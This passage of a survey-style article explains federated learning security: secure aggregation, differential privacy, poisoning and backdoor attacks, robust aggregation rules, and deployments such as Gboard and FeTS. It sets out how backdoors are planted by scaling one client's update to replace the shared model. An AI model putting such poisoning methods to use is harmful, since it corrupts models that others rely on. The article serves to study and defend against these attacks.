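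Each of a model's millions of weights needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging that many numbers, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and expands it into a long series of random-looking numbers. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, calculate that in a group of 1,024 clients with about a million values each, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Each client's overhead grows in proportion to the size of the group, but *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later design that slows this growth considerably.

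### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection. If Chloe's message never arrives, the other two messages add up to 22, which still includes her masks of 2 and 9. The clients therefore use a threshold scheme to share out the secrets behind their masks in advance, so Ana and Ben can help the server rebuild Chloe's. The server subtracts 2 and 9 from 22 and gets 11, the correct total for Ana and Ben.

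This fix creates a new problem if Chloe's message was only late. The server now has her message, −10, and both her masks, so it can calculate −10 + 2 + 9 = 1, which is her private value. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second mask that each client chooses alone. If Chloe's is 6, she sends −4 instead of −10. The other clients hold shares of this mask too, but an honest client reveals only one kind of share for each person. For Chloe, they reveal shares of the masks she has in common with others if she drops out, or shares of her own mask if she stays. If she is treated as having dropped out and her message then arrives late, the server can calculate only −4 + 2 + 9 = 7, because it cannot remove her own mask of 6.

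A dishonest server could try to collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that Chloe had dropped out and others that she had not. Bonawitz and colleagues guard against this by requiring shares from two-thirds of the clients instead of just over half, or from four-fifths if the server can also read some clients' memory. The higher threshold means that a round fails after fewer dropouts.

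Secure aggregation also suits small groups of institutions. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses pairwise masks and dropout recovery for models trained on recordings of brain activity.

### What the server can still learn from totals

Secure aggregation protects each round separately, so a server may learn more by comparing rounds. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one round with users 1, 2 and 3, followed by another with only users 1 and 2. If the users' models have barely changed, subtracting the second total from the first reveals user 3's model.

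The server can work out individual values from the totals of several rounds, even if no round includes everyone. Suppose each person's value stays the same between rounds. Ana and Ben's total is 11, Ben and Chloe's is 8, and Ana and Chloe's is 5. These totals count each person twice, so the three values add up to 24 ÷ 2 = 12. Ana's value is therefore 12 − 8 = 4, and the server can find the others in the same way. Jinhyun So and colleagues show that even an honest server that picks users at random can probably separate every user's model after about as many rounds as there are users.

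This is a worst case because it assumes the local models stay the same. They change a lot early in training, but less as the model settles. To prevent the server from ever isolating one person, So and colleagues propose keeping users in fixed batches that always take part together. Each round then has fewer participants on average, which slows training.

A malicious server could also invent clients. If Ben and Chloe are fake, the server knows their values and can subtract them from the total to find Ana's. Bonawitz and colleagues rely on a register of identities in their 2017 protocol so that the server cannot simulate an unlimited number of clients. But the register helps only if false identities are hard to create. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) identifies a similar weakness when clients audit the server, since the server might select only clients it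 controls.

A server can defeat secure aggregation by tampering with the model, even when every client is real. If it arranges for everyone except Ana to have a zero at some position in the update, the total at that position is Ana's value. Suimon and colleagues propose revealing a total only at positions where a minimum number of clients have non-zero values. Their method lets the server see which positions each client contributed to, which they consider a minor risk. But in the keyboard model described earlier, those positions would reveal the words each person had typed.

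### Differential privacy and its cost

Even if the server sees only totals, the finished model may reveal something about the people in its data. Differential privacy sets a limit on this by adding random noise. A training procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Suppose an attacker first thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. After seeing the result, the attacker can be at most 73% sure if ε is 1, but could be 99.995% sure if ε is 10. Practical versions of this guarantee also allow a small probability, δ, that the limit does not hold. In the NIST competition,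 δ was 1 in 100,000.

To provide differential privacy during training, a client first clips the gradient from each record, shrinking it if it exceeds a set size. This limits how much any record can affect the update. The client then adds enough random noise to hide any single record's effect. Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) requires more noise, which also hides some of the patterns the model is supposed to learn.

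De Carvalho Bertoli measured both sides of this trade-off on the soybean data:

| Privacy setting | Accuracy of the membership attack | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 53% | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 16–47% |
| Random guessing | About 26% | About 25% |

At ε = 10 the attack did no better than guessing, but the model was close to useless. The two columns come from different training set-ups, and the dataset was very small. The noise needed to hide one record distorts an average over a few dozen records much more than an average over thousands, so these figures do not show that strong privacy always harms a model this much.

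The results for ε = 200 also show why it is risky to judge a defence by one attack. The mathematical guarantee at this setting is so weak that it is practically meaningless, yet one simple attack identified none of a client's 13 training records when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of other records. De Carvalho Bertoli's combined attack found four of the 13.

If the server adds the noise, the clients must trust it with their original updates. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, they don't need to trust the server, but the total contains much more noise. Secure aggregation is a compromise in which the server sees only the total, so each client can add just a share of the noise. With 100 clients, each could add noise one-tenth as large as it would need alone, provided the others add theirs too.

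### What each layer protects

| Layer | What it protects | Against whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data local | The original records | A thief who breaks into the server | Updates can reveal data |
| Large batches and several local steps | Individual examples, often but not always | A curious server | A malicious server or a stronger text attack |
| Checking the model | Examples that a tampered model would expose | A malicious server | Tampering that the checks miss |
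| Secure aggregation | Individual updates | A curious server, or a malicious one in some versions | The total, comparisons between rounds and fake clients |
| Noise added by clients | Any one record, within the limit set by ε | The server, other clients and users of the model | Lower accuracy |
| Noise added by the server | Any one record, within the limit set by ε | Other clients and users of the model | The server sees the original updates |

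These layers mainly protect confidentiality. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) notes that secure aggregation with one server typically doesn't guarantee a correct result if a participant is malicious. A client can submit a false value, and the server can announce a false total. Because secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server cannot check them for signs of poisoning.

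## Poisoned updates and the rules meant to resist them

A dishonest hospital in a federated project can damage the shared model without breaking into the server, because the server averages the hospital's update into the model. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a client's training records, for example by swapping their labels, and lets the client train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and writes the update directly. Some attackers want to make the model less accurate for everyone, while others want to plant a backdoor that causes errors only on certain inputs.

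The server cannot inspect the training records, so it struggles to tell genuine variation in the data from manipulation (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026, *Trustworthy Edge AI*). It can look for strange updates, but a strange update may only mean that a hospital has unusual patients.

### Why one client is enough

If five clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for the same model weight, the mean is 10.8, although four of the five values are close to 1. If the fifth client can guess what the others will send, it can choose the result. To make the average −3, it sends 5 × (−3) − 4.0 = −19. A weighted average has the same problem unless the dishonest client's update is given zero weight. According to *GuardFed* (2025), Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine client.

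The same arithmetic lets an attacker replace the whole model. Let G be the current model and X a version the attacker has trained to contain a backdoor. In a round with n equally weighted clients, the attacker sends n(X − G). Late in training the honest updates are small, so the new model is roughly G + n(X − G)/n = X, and the server sends the attacker's model to every client.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors this way using one client in one round. In a test on handwritten digits, the client multiplied its update by 30 and the model classified 7s as 1s. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the client multiplied its update by 100 and the model classified green cars as birds.

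### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation rules limit how far a few clients can move the result. The simplest takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. A trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. The server is set to withstand a chosen number of attackers, f. Each of the n updates gets a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it. The server then adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. In the example, with f = 1, each update's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the update of 50 scores about 4,800.

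Norm clipping keeps every update but limits its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the norm exceeds a bound M, the server scales down all the update's values by the same factor so that the norm equals M. The server then averages all the updates as usual.

| Rule | Result for the five updates | Attackers tolerated among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.8 | 0 |
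| Median | 1.0 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 1.03 | 49, if the server drops 49 at each end |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 48, if the server sets f that high |
| Norm clipping, M = 1.5 | 1.1 | No sharp limit |

The limits for the median, trimmed mean and Krum come from conditions listed by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a comparison of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences. These conditions assume that honest clients have similar data. Tolerating an attacker means only that the result stays close to the honest updates, so the attacker can still do some harm. If each update is clipped to a norm of at most M, f attackers among n clients can contribute at most fM/n to the average, so their maximum influence grows steadily with their number rather than jumping at a threshold.

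Norm clipping depends on a good choice of the bound M. Honest updates usually shrink as the model converges, so a bound that suits the start of training lets attackers send overly large updates later. Lycklama and colleagues set M at 1.5 times the median norm in each round. This stopped the one-round attacks and kept the success rate of backdoors on common inputs below 10% when one malicious client took part in every round. But the backdoor worked more than half the time when attackers made up about 27% of the clients in each digit-recognition round.

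### Attacks inside the normal range

An attacker can avoid looking like an outlier by staying within the spread of the honest updates. Suppose 12 of 50 clients are dishonest, and the honest values for some weight follow a bell curve. The attackers all send a value about a third of a standard deviation below the honest mean. Of the 38 honest clients, about 14 will send lower values and 24 will send higher ones. In sorted order, the attackers hold places 15 to 26. The median of 50 values lies between places 25 and 26, so it is the attackers' value. The shift is small, but they can repeat it for every weight in every round.

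The small shift used in this attack, known as A Little Is Enough, is only sometimes enough to do much damage. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the defences they tried, the attack cut accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 95.1% to 57.6%. On CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%, while sending random noise cut it to 50.3%. They think the formula for the size of the shift gave values too small for CIFAR-10, so an attacker would have to tune the size by hand.

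These rules can also discard or shrink honest updates from clients with unusual data. Suppose the fifth client in the earlier example is a children's hospital that honestly reports 5.0. The median is still 1.0, the trimmed mean drops the hospital's value, Krum does not select it and norm clipping cuts it to 1.5. The model therefore learns little or nothing from the only client that treats children.

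The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the rules on CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6%, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum, which uses one client's update per round, reached 46.9%.

Differences between honest clients also give attackers more room to hide. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate the MNIST model remained under model poisoning, averaged over the attacks, when each client sent a single gradient per round:

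| Rule | Clients have similar data | Clients have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

When clients' data differed, the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than no defence. FLTrust remained effective because the server has a small, clean dataset of its own. The server computes a reference update from that dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. This requirement is hard to meet because people often choose federated learning when no central party has representative data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ.

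Backdoors on rare inputs exploit the same weakness. Lycklama and colleagues tried to make a model read 7s written in the European style as 1s. Few honest clients had such digits, so few of their updates corrected the error. With norm clipping and one malicious client in every round, the backdoor took 75 rounds to work half the time. A similar attack on CIFAR-10, which taught the model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, took 500 rounds. Attackers can also make common inputs rare by adding an artificial mark, such as a small pattern of pixels. A norm bound tight enough to block these attacks would also stop the model from learning rare cases from honest clients.

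### How many attackers to expect

Researchers disagree about how much poisoning attacks matter outside the laboratory. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that earlier studies had assumed attackers with unrealistic resources. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. The researchers considered 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

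At those levels, untargeted attacks on plain averaging reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% with data poisoning and to 82.9% with model poisoning. On a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm clipping or another robust rule, the loss was no more than one percentage point. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that simple defences that need little computation were enough for systems with thousands of clients or more.

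Their evidence is stronger for norm clipping than for plain averaging. They scored each run by its maximum accuracy, so a model that did well before an attack ruined it could still receive a good score. They also left out backdoors. Lycklama and colleagues' attacker needed to be picked only once to plant a backdoor when the server did not limit the size of updates. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 clients at random per round, the chance of picking at least one malicious client is 0.5% in a given round but over 99% across 1,000 rounds.

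Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* by testing backdoors. They simulated 100 clients with uneven data and unreliable connections, and the server picked 10 clients at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and the server used plain averaging with no defence. The researchers averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training rather than reporting only the final round.

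Attacks that had worked almost uniformly well in idealised tests became inconsistent. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, a backdoor aimed at rare inputs stayed effective while three other attacks did poorly. On another tabular dataset, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research exaggerated the danger but backdoors remain a real threat.

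The two studies are compatible, because they tested different attacks and Chen and colleagues used no defence. Neither study establishes how many attackers to expect. The lowest share of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues tested, 1%, is ten times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic for data poisoning. However, Chen and colleagues did not let attackers scale up their updates, reasoning that this visibly harms the model. Their tests therefore excluded the one-round attack, which norm clipping is best at stopping.

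Both studies mainly concern large populations of devices. In a project with ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in such groups, but they dismissed model poisoning without testing it, arguing that contracts and professional IT staff make it unlikely. A small federation therefore depends on its least secure member to keep attackers out.

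Many operators may have no defence in place. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities, and only three offer a rule designed to resist poisoning.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

Median, trimmed mean and Krum all require the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe held the values 4, 7 and 1. If Ben sends 700 instead of 7, the server receives a total of 705 and cannot tell who caused it. Norm clipping has the same difficulty, because the server cannot shrink an update it cannot see, and a malicious client will not do so voluntarily.

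A zero-knowledge proof offers a way out. It lets a client convince the server that a statement about its update is true without revealing anything else about the update. *RoFL* combines such proofs with secure aggregation in four steps:

1. The client publishes a commitment to each value in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the value, but the client cannot change the value afterwards.
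2. The client attaches a proof that the committed values obey a bound, such as a maximum norm.
3. The server checks the proof, and if it fails, discards the update and flags the client.
4. The server combines the commitments and checks them against the total from secure aggregation, so that a client cannot prove something about one update and submit another.

The last step works because some commitments can be added without being opened. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form gᵛhʳ, where v is the hidden value, r is a random number, and g and h are public. Multiplying the commitments to v₁ and v₂ gives gᵛ¹⁺ᵛ²hʳ¹⁺ʳ², a commitment to their sum.

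In *RoFL*, clients can reveal their norms so that the server can calculate the median and set the bound. Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor loss of privacy.

Proofs for millions of values take time, and so does waiting for phones to reply. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) report in *Armadillo* that their design needs three exchanges between the server and 1,000 clients, while the best earlier design that could finish a round despite disruption needed 9 to 13. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computing in the new design. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reduces the work by checking the norm probabilistically, so an oversized update can pass the check with a probability that depends on how far it exceeds the limit.

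A project may also have to accept a weaker privacy guarantee against its server in exchange for a stronger guarantee against its clients. *Armadillo* protects clients' privacy only if the server follows the protocol. Some earlier designs were meant to protect privacy even against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues argue that nobody had proved they still did so once the checks on updates were added.

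A proof that an update is within a size limit does not show that the update is honest. If the bound is 10, Ben can no longer send 700, but he can send 10 or −10, which changes the total from 12 to 15 or −5. The slow backdoors on rare inputs also pass, because each of their updates is within the bound. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that clients can also prove they carried out a training step correctly, though practical systems favour simpler statements to save computing. Even that stronger proof would not help against data poisoning, because a client can carry out the step correctly on false records.

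A bound on each update does not limit how many updates one person sends. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* suggests using group signatures, which can reveal that two updates came from the same member without identifying that member. But someone who has joined under several names can still send an update under each.

### Adding a blockchain

Some projects record model updates on a blockchain, a shared record designed so that nobody can quietly alter past entries. The record can show which update a client submitted and when, but not whether the update was honest. Sen and Dasgupta add that getting many computers to agree on each entry causes delays and takes computing power.

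In *Resilient Federated Chain*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) try to make the blockchain part of the defence. They divide the clients into pools that each train a candidate model. The network tests the candidates on public validation data, adds the best one to the chain and starts the next round from it. An attacker in one pool can therefore spoil only that pool's candidate, which should then score too poorly to be chosen.

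They tested this in simulations with 200 clients on CIFAR-10 and other small image tasks. In the attacks shown here, malicious clients trained on false labels and scaled up their updates:

| Design | Accuracy with no attack | One pool attacked | All pools attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, plain average | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Pools, plain average | 96% | 96% | 16% |
| One server, Krum | 84% | 82% | 84% |
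| Pools, Krum | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Pools worked very well when the attacker was confined to one of them. When every pool contained an attacker, the pools alone gave almost no protection, and Krum did just as well on an ordinary server. An attacker who can register clients in every pool would therefore remove the design's main advantage. The benefit in the one-pool case comes from training and testing several candidates, which a single trusted server could do without a blockchain. The blockchain allows the system to choose a candidate without such a server.

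The results for backdoors are less convincing. With one pool attacked and plain averaging inside the pools, the CIFAR-10 model still scored 70% on the attacker's task. García-Márquez and colleagues count the defence as a success because the model's loss on that task, a measure of error, was high at about 6. They infer that the model gave the attacker's answers with low confidence, so an operator could filter them out. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the model's top answer always has a probability of at least 10%. When that answer matches the attacker's target, the loss can be at most about 2.3. The high average must therefore come from images on which the backdoor failed, and it is no evidence that the model was unsure about the rest.

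## What federated deployments show

Most of the attacks and defences described so far come from experiments. Supporters of federated learning also point to systems in real use, above all Google's keyboard and several large medical projects. These projects prove that federated training works outside the laboratory, but their published results are mainly about accuracy. Few tested whether an attacker could extract data or corrupt the model. Evidence that data was kept in place is also easily mistaken for evidence that it remained secret.

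### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, has more than 5 billion downloads. Its language models suggest the next word and help correct typing errors. In Google's original design, phones trained the models on what their owners typed and sent the resulting model updates to Google.

In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) tested how much one of these updates reveals. They extracted the next-word model from the app, trained it on short text messages from a public collection, and tried to recover the messages from the changed weights. The model has a separate output value for each of 9,502 words. Training tends to raise the values of words the user typed and lower the others, so the direction of each change shows which words were typed. For the sentence "learning online is not so private", the changes identified exactly those six words.

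To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith had the updated model build sentences from the recovered words, then kept those whose probability had risen most during training. Batches of up to 256 sentences gave little protection. Adding noise to the update helped only when the noise was large enough to damage the model.

Suliman and Leith worked on a copy of the model and did not break into Google's systems. Their attack needs one person's separate update. Secure aggregation would hide that update, but they noted that Gboard did not yet use it. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that by the following year Google had trained more than twenty Gboard models with differential privacy, but only two with secure aggregation as well. For the others, Google relied on access lists, approval by several people and code reviews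 to keep its staff away from individual updates, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). These measures may have worked well, but users could not check them.

Google reports its differential privacy guarantee as ρ (rho), which suits training over many rounds. As with ε, smaller values mean stronger privacy. Xu and colleagues' models have ρ values between about 0.2 and 2, and a ρ of 0.89 corresponds to an ε of about 9. An ε of 9 is a loose limit on what an attacker could learn, but it covers everything a phone contributed rather than a single record, and a real attacker would probably learn much less. Because Google's server adds the noise, the guarantee does not protect users from Google.

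The noise reduced accuracy very little. Models for US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English performed within half a percent of earlier versions trained without it. Gboard avoided the heavy losses of the soybean experiment largely because each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones. A larger population also helps, because each phone can take part less often. The model for Portugal, with about 0.8 million phones, had a ρ of 1.86, while the one for Brazil, with 16.6 million, had a ρ of 0.45. A group of ten hospitals has too few participants to expect such a favourable trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

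### Hospitals and drug companies

The Federated Tumor Segmentation project (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and deadly brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Of those sites, 49 took part in the federated training, with 5,493 patients between them. Scans from another 16 sites came from a public dataset, and the other six sites were used only for testing.

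Each site sent its updates over an encrypted connection to a server at the University of Pennsylvania, which combined them inside Intel's protected hardware. The training scans stayed at the hospitals, though the project gathered 332 test cases in one place to make evaluation easier.

On the participating sites' own test cases, the final model outlined the part of the tumour relevant to surgery 33% more accurately than the initial model, which had been trained on only 231 public cases. Pati and colleagues also compared the final model with a combination of four models, each trained by one of the four largest sites on its own data. Those sites held about a third of the federation's data, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The model also did not improve significantly when the project went from 2,471 cases to the full dataset. Federation clearly gave smaller hospitals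 a better model than the public one, but far fewer participants may have been enough to provide most of the benefit.

FeTS also tested integrity by accident, when one hospital, Site 48, supplied scans with faulty labels. The organisers discovered this only after training had finished. Pati and colleagues found no sign that the labels had harmed the shared model and described federated learning as robust to such problems. However, Site 48 had only 46 cases, so it carried less than 1% of the weight in the average. Its errors were also unintentional. An attacker could have scaled up its update, and the server used ordinary federated averaging, which has no defence against that.

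Pati and colleagues relied on "trusted sites" whose members knew one another personally, and left a detailed study of privacy to later research. They then published the model, so anyone could try a membership attack on it. The project has continued as a free software tool and a competition. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes competition tasks on combining updates and on making models work at new hospitals. Six teams competed in 2024, according to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*.

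During the Covid pandemic, 20 institutions used federated learning to train EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient will need from a chest X-ray and medical records. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) report that the project used 16,148 cases and sent only weight updates to the central server, over encrypted links. The shared model scored an average of 16% higher than models trained at a single hospital when tested on each hospital's own patients, and 38% higher when tested on patients from all the hospitals. These figures do not show how it would have compared with a model trained on pooled records. The project released the model publicly in October 2020.

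Encryption protected the updates from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from the server. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that someone might reconstruct training images from updates. They tried a possible safeguard, in which each site sent only the largest 25% of its weight changes, and found that the model remained about as accurate. This result doesn't show that the safeguard prevents reconstruction. The attacks on low-rank adaptation described earlier recovered text from updates that also contained only a small share of the numbers in a full update.

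A later study, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), compared federated and local models using data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. It scored the models by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking of patients by risk. Federation raised AUC by about 0.06 on average for a neural network, but by only 0.002 for a simpler statistical model. The significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, so large hospitals may take on the risks of sharing updates for little return.

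Federated learning can expose patient data through shared model updates even when the data never leaves its owner. *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing* concluded from the absence of any data transfer that patients' privacy "was maintained", but *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* reconstructed individual chest X-rays from shared updates in a simulation of 36 institutions. The attack worked especially well late in training. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in their tests, so hospitals cannot assume that a well-trained model is safe to keep updating.

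In MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies used federated learning to train models that predict the behaviour of potential drugs, without showing one another their compounds or test results. Each company kept the last part of its model private and shared updates only for the common part, under secure aggregation. In their 2023 results paper, the partners reported that every company got better predictions than its own local models gave. They also had the platform audited for privacy and security, but an audit does not measure how much a competitor could learn from the shared part of the model.

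### National laboratories

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes much larger models trained across US national laboratories. In one project, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos continued training Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights, passing only the weights between sites. They tested the system on public scientific papers, then used it on classified machines to train models on the laboratories' proprietary data.

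A separate project used four supercomputers to train a model with 7 billion weights on a public set of chemistry problems. The shared model beat every site's local model. However, the researchers had given each site different kinds of problem, so a local model was likely to do badly on kinds it had never seen. They could have pooled this public data, but they report no comparison with a model trained on all of it in one place.

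Kotevska and colleagues argue that laboratories should justify their safeguards in three steps:

1. Write a threat model that names the possible attacks and the information at stake.
2. Explain why each safeguard suits those threats, instead of switching on every available one.
3. Before releasing a model, its test scores or its outputs, check whether the release is safe.

The first step matters because a laboratory may need to protect more than individual records. Differential privacy can hide whether one document was in the training data, but that does not hide a secret project mentioned in thousands of documents.

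The laboratories have shown that they can train together without moving their data, but how much someone could learn about that data from the shared weights remains largely unmeasured. Kotevska and colleagues say that nobody has validated a way to measure this leakage at the largest scale under realistic conditions, or to trace a leak to the participant responsible. Newer methods that aim to protect privacy with less loss of accuracy have worked only in controlled settings.

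Kotevska and colleagues also provide evidence on availability, which the medical studies hardly covered. In both projects, a central server waited for every site to finish before starting the next round, so one supercomputer's job queue could delay every site. Waiting sometimes took longer than training. In a simulation, a method that accounted for these queues reached its target accuracy 60% faster than standard methods. Long runs also had to save their progress so that a failure did not mean starting again. Keeping data at several sites did not make training more resilient, because each site could hold up the rest.

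### Central training in protected hardware

Google has since moved some Gboard training off the phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones upload encrypted training data to Google's servers. The servers process it inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading the contents. The process has four steps:

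1. The phone checks a public log for the software that manages the encryption keys and for a policy listing the programs that may use the data.
2. It encrypts the data under that policy and uploads it.
3. The key service, which also runs in TEEs, gives decryption keys only to the listed programs.
4. Those programs train the model and release results with noise added.

Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition that emphasises users' control over their data rather than where it is stored. In the usual sense of the term, it is central training because the data leaves the phone, although Google claims the data stays secret afterwards.

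Daly and colleagues compared the two designs on Japanese and English models:

| Measure | Training on phones | Training in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Phones used, Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million, collected in about six days |
| Noise needed for ρ = 0.232 after 5,000 rounds, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| ρ of the models in a live test, English | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time, English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

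The noise figures are multiples of the largest update the system allows from one phone. In the live test, with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast and changed suggestions about as often with the new model as with the old one.

The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and connected at the right moment. Of the 35.5 million phones available for the Japanese model, 20.5 million never received any work, and another 6.5 million received some but never finished it. In the new system, a phone only has to upload its data once, and the server can then spread that phone's contributions evenly over the run. For the English model, this reduced the maximum number of times one phone could take part from eight to three, so less noise was needed.

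The new design lets anyone read the programs in the public log and see how they add noise, whereas users of the old system could not verify what the server did with their updates. The hardware also prevents an operator from rerunning a training round many times and averaging the released results, which would remove much of the noise. For this reason, the system restarts after a crash only from a point after the last released result.

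Computing the updates with known code on the server also helps protect integrity, though Daly and colleagues did not measure this in their experiments. A dishonest user can still upload false text but can no longer send an arbitrary update. This rules out model poisoning by users, which did more damage than data poisoning in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests.

The main drawback is that security depends heavily on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses. An attacker who defeated the new hardware could obtain the original text from millions of phones, whereas one who broke into the old server could obtain updates, or only totals where Google used secure aggregation. The system uses chips from only two manufacturers, AMD and Intel, so a single flaw could affect a large part of it. Google limits the exposure by making decryption keys expire, but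 it enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

Suliman and Leith argued in 2022 that defences such as TEEs and secure aggregation are either impractical or depend on an honest server, and that users who trust the server don't need federated learning. Google's system has trained models with up to 10 million weights, so such defences can be practical for small models. Its public log reduces the need to trust the server, but users must still trust the chip makers and whoever reads the log on their behalf.

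The choice between the designs depends on who holds the data. Phones have little computing power and unreliable connections, so Google gains a lot by moving the work to its servers. Hospitals and laboratories often have capable machines, and the law or their own rules may forbid them from sending records elsewhere, even in encrypted form. They can still use protected hardware to combine their updates, as FeTS did. A flaw in that hardware would expose the updates but not the scans.

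## Learning among peers without a central server

In most federated projects, training stops if the server fails, and an intruder who takes over the server can read or replace everyone's model. Peer-to-peer learning removes the server. The participants, or nodes, send their models directly to one another and do the averaging themselves.

### One round of gossip averaging

In the usual method, gossip averaging, each node communicates with only a few others, its neighbours. In each round, a node trains on its own data, exchanges models with its neighbours and replaces its model with a weighted average:

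wᵢ(new) = Σ Aᵢⱼ wⱼ, summed over node i and its neighbours,

where wⱼ is node j's model after training and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives it. These weights form the mixing matrix, which has a zero for every pair of nodes without a link. In the standard design, each row and each column adds up to 1, so mixing does not change the average of all the models.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev form a ring in that order, with Dev linked back to Ana. Each gives a weight of one-third to their own model and to each neighbour's. The table follows a single number in the model through one round:

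| Node | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Chloe | Weight on Dev | After training | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 12 | 8 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 |
| Dev | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 9 | 7 |

Ana's new value is (12 + 3 + 9)/3 = 8. The average of the four values is still 6, but they now range from 4 to 8 instead of 0 to 12. More rounds would bring them closer together, although the nodes' own training keeps making them diverge. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary federated learning is a special case of this arrangement, in which the network is a star with the server at its centre.

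### What a node can learn about the others

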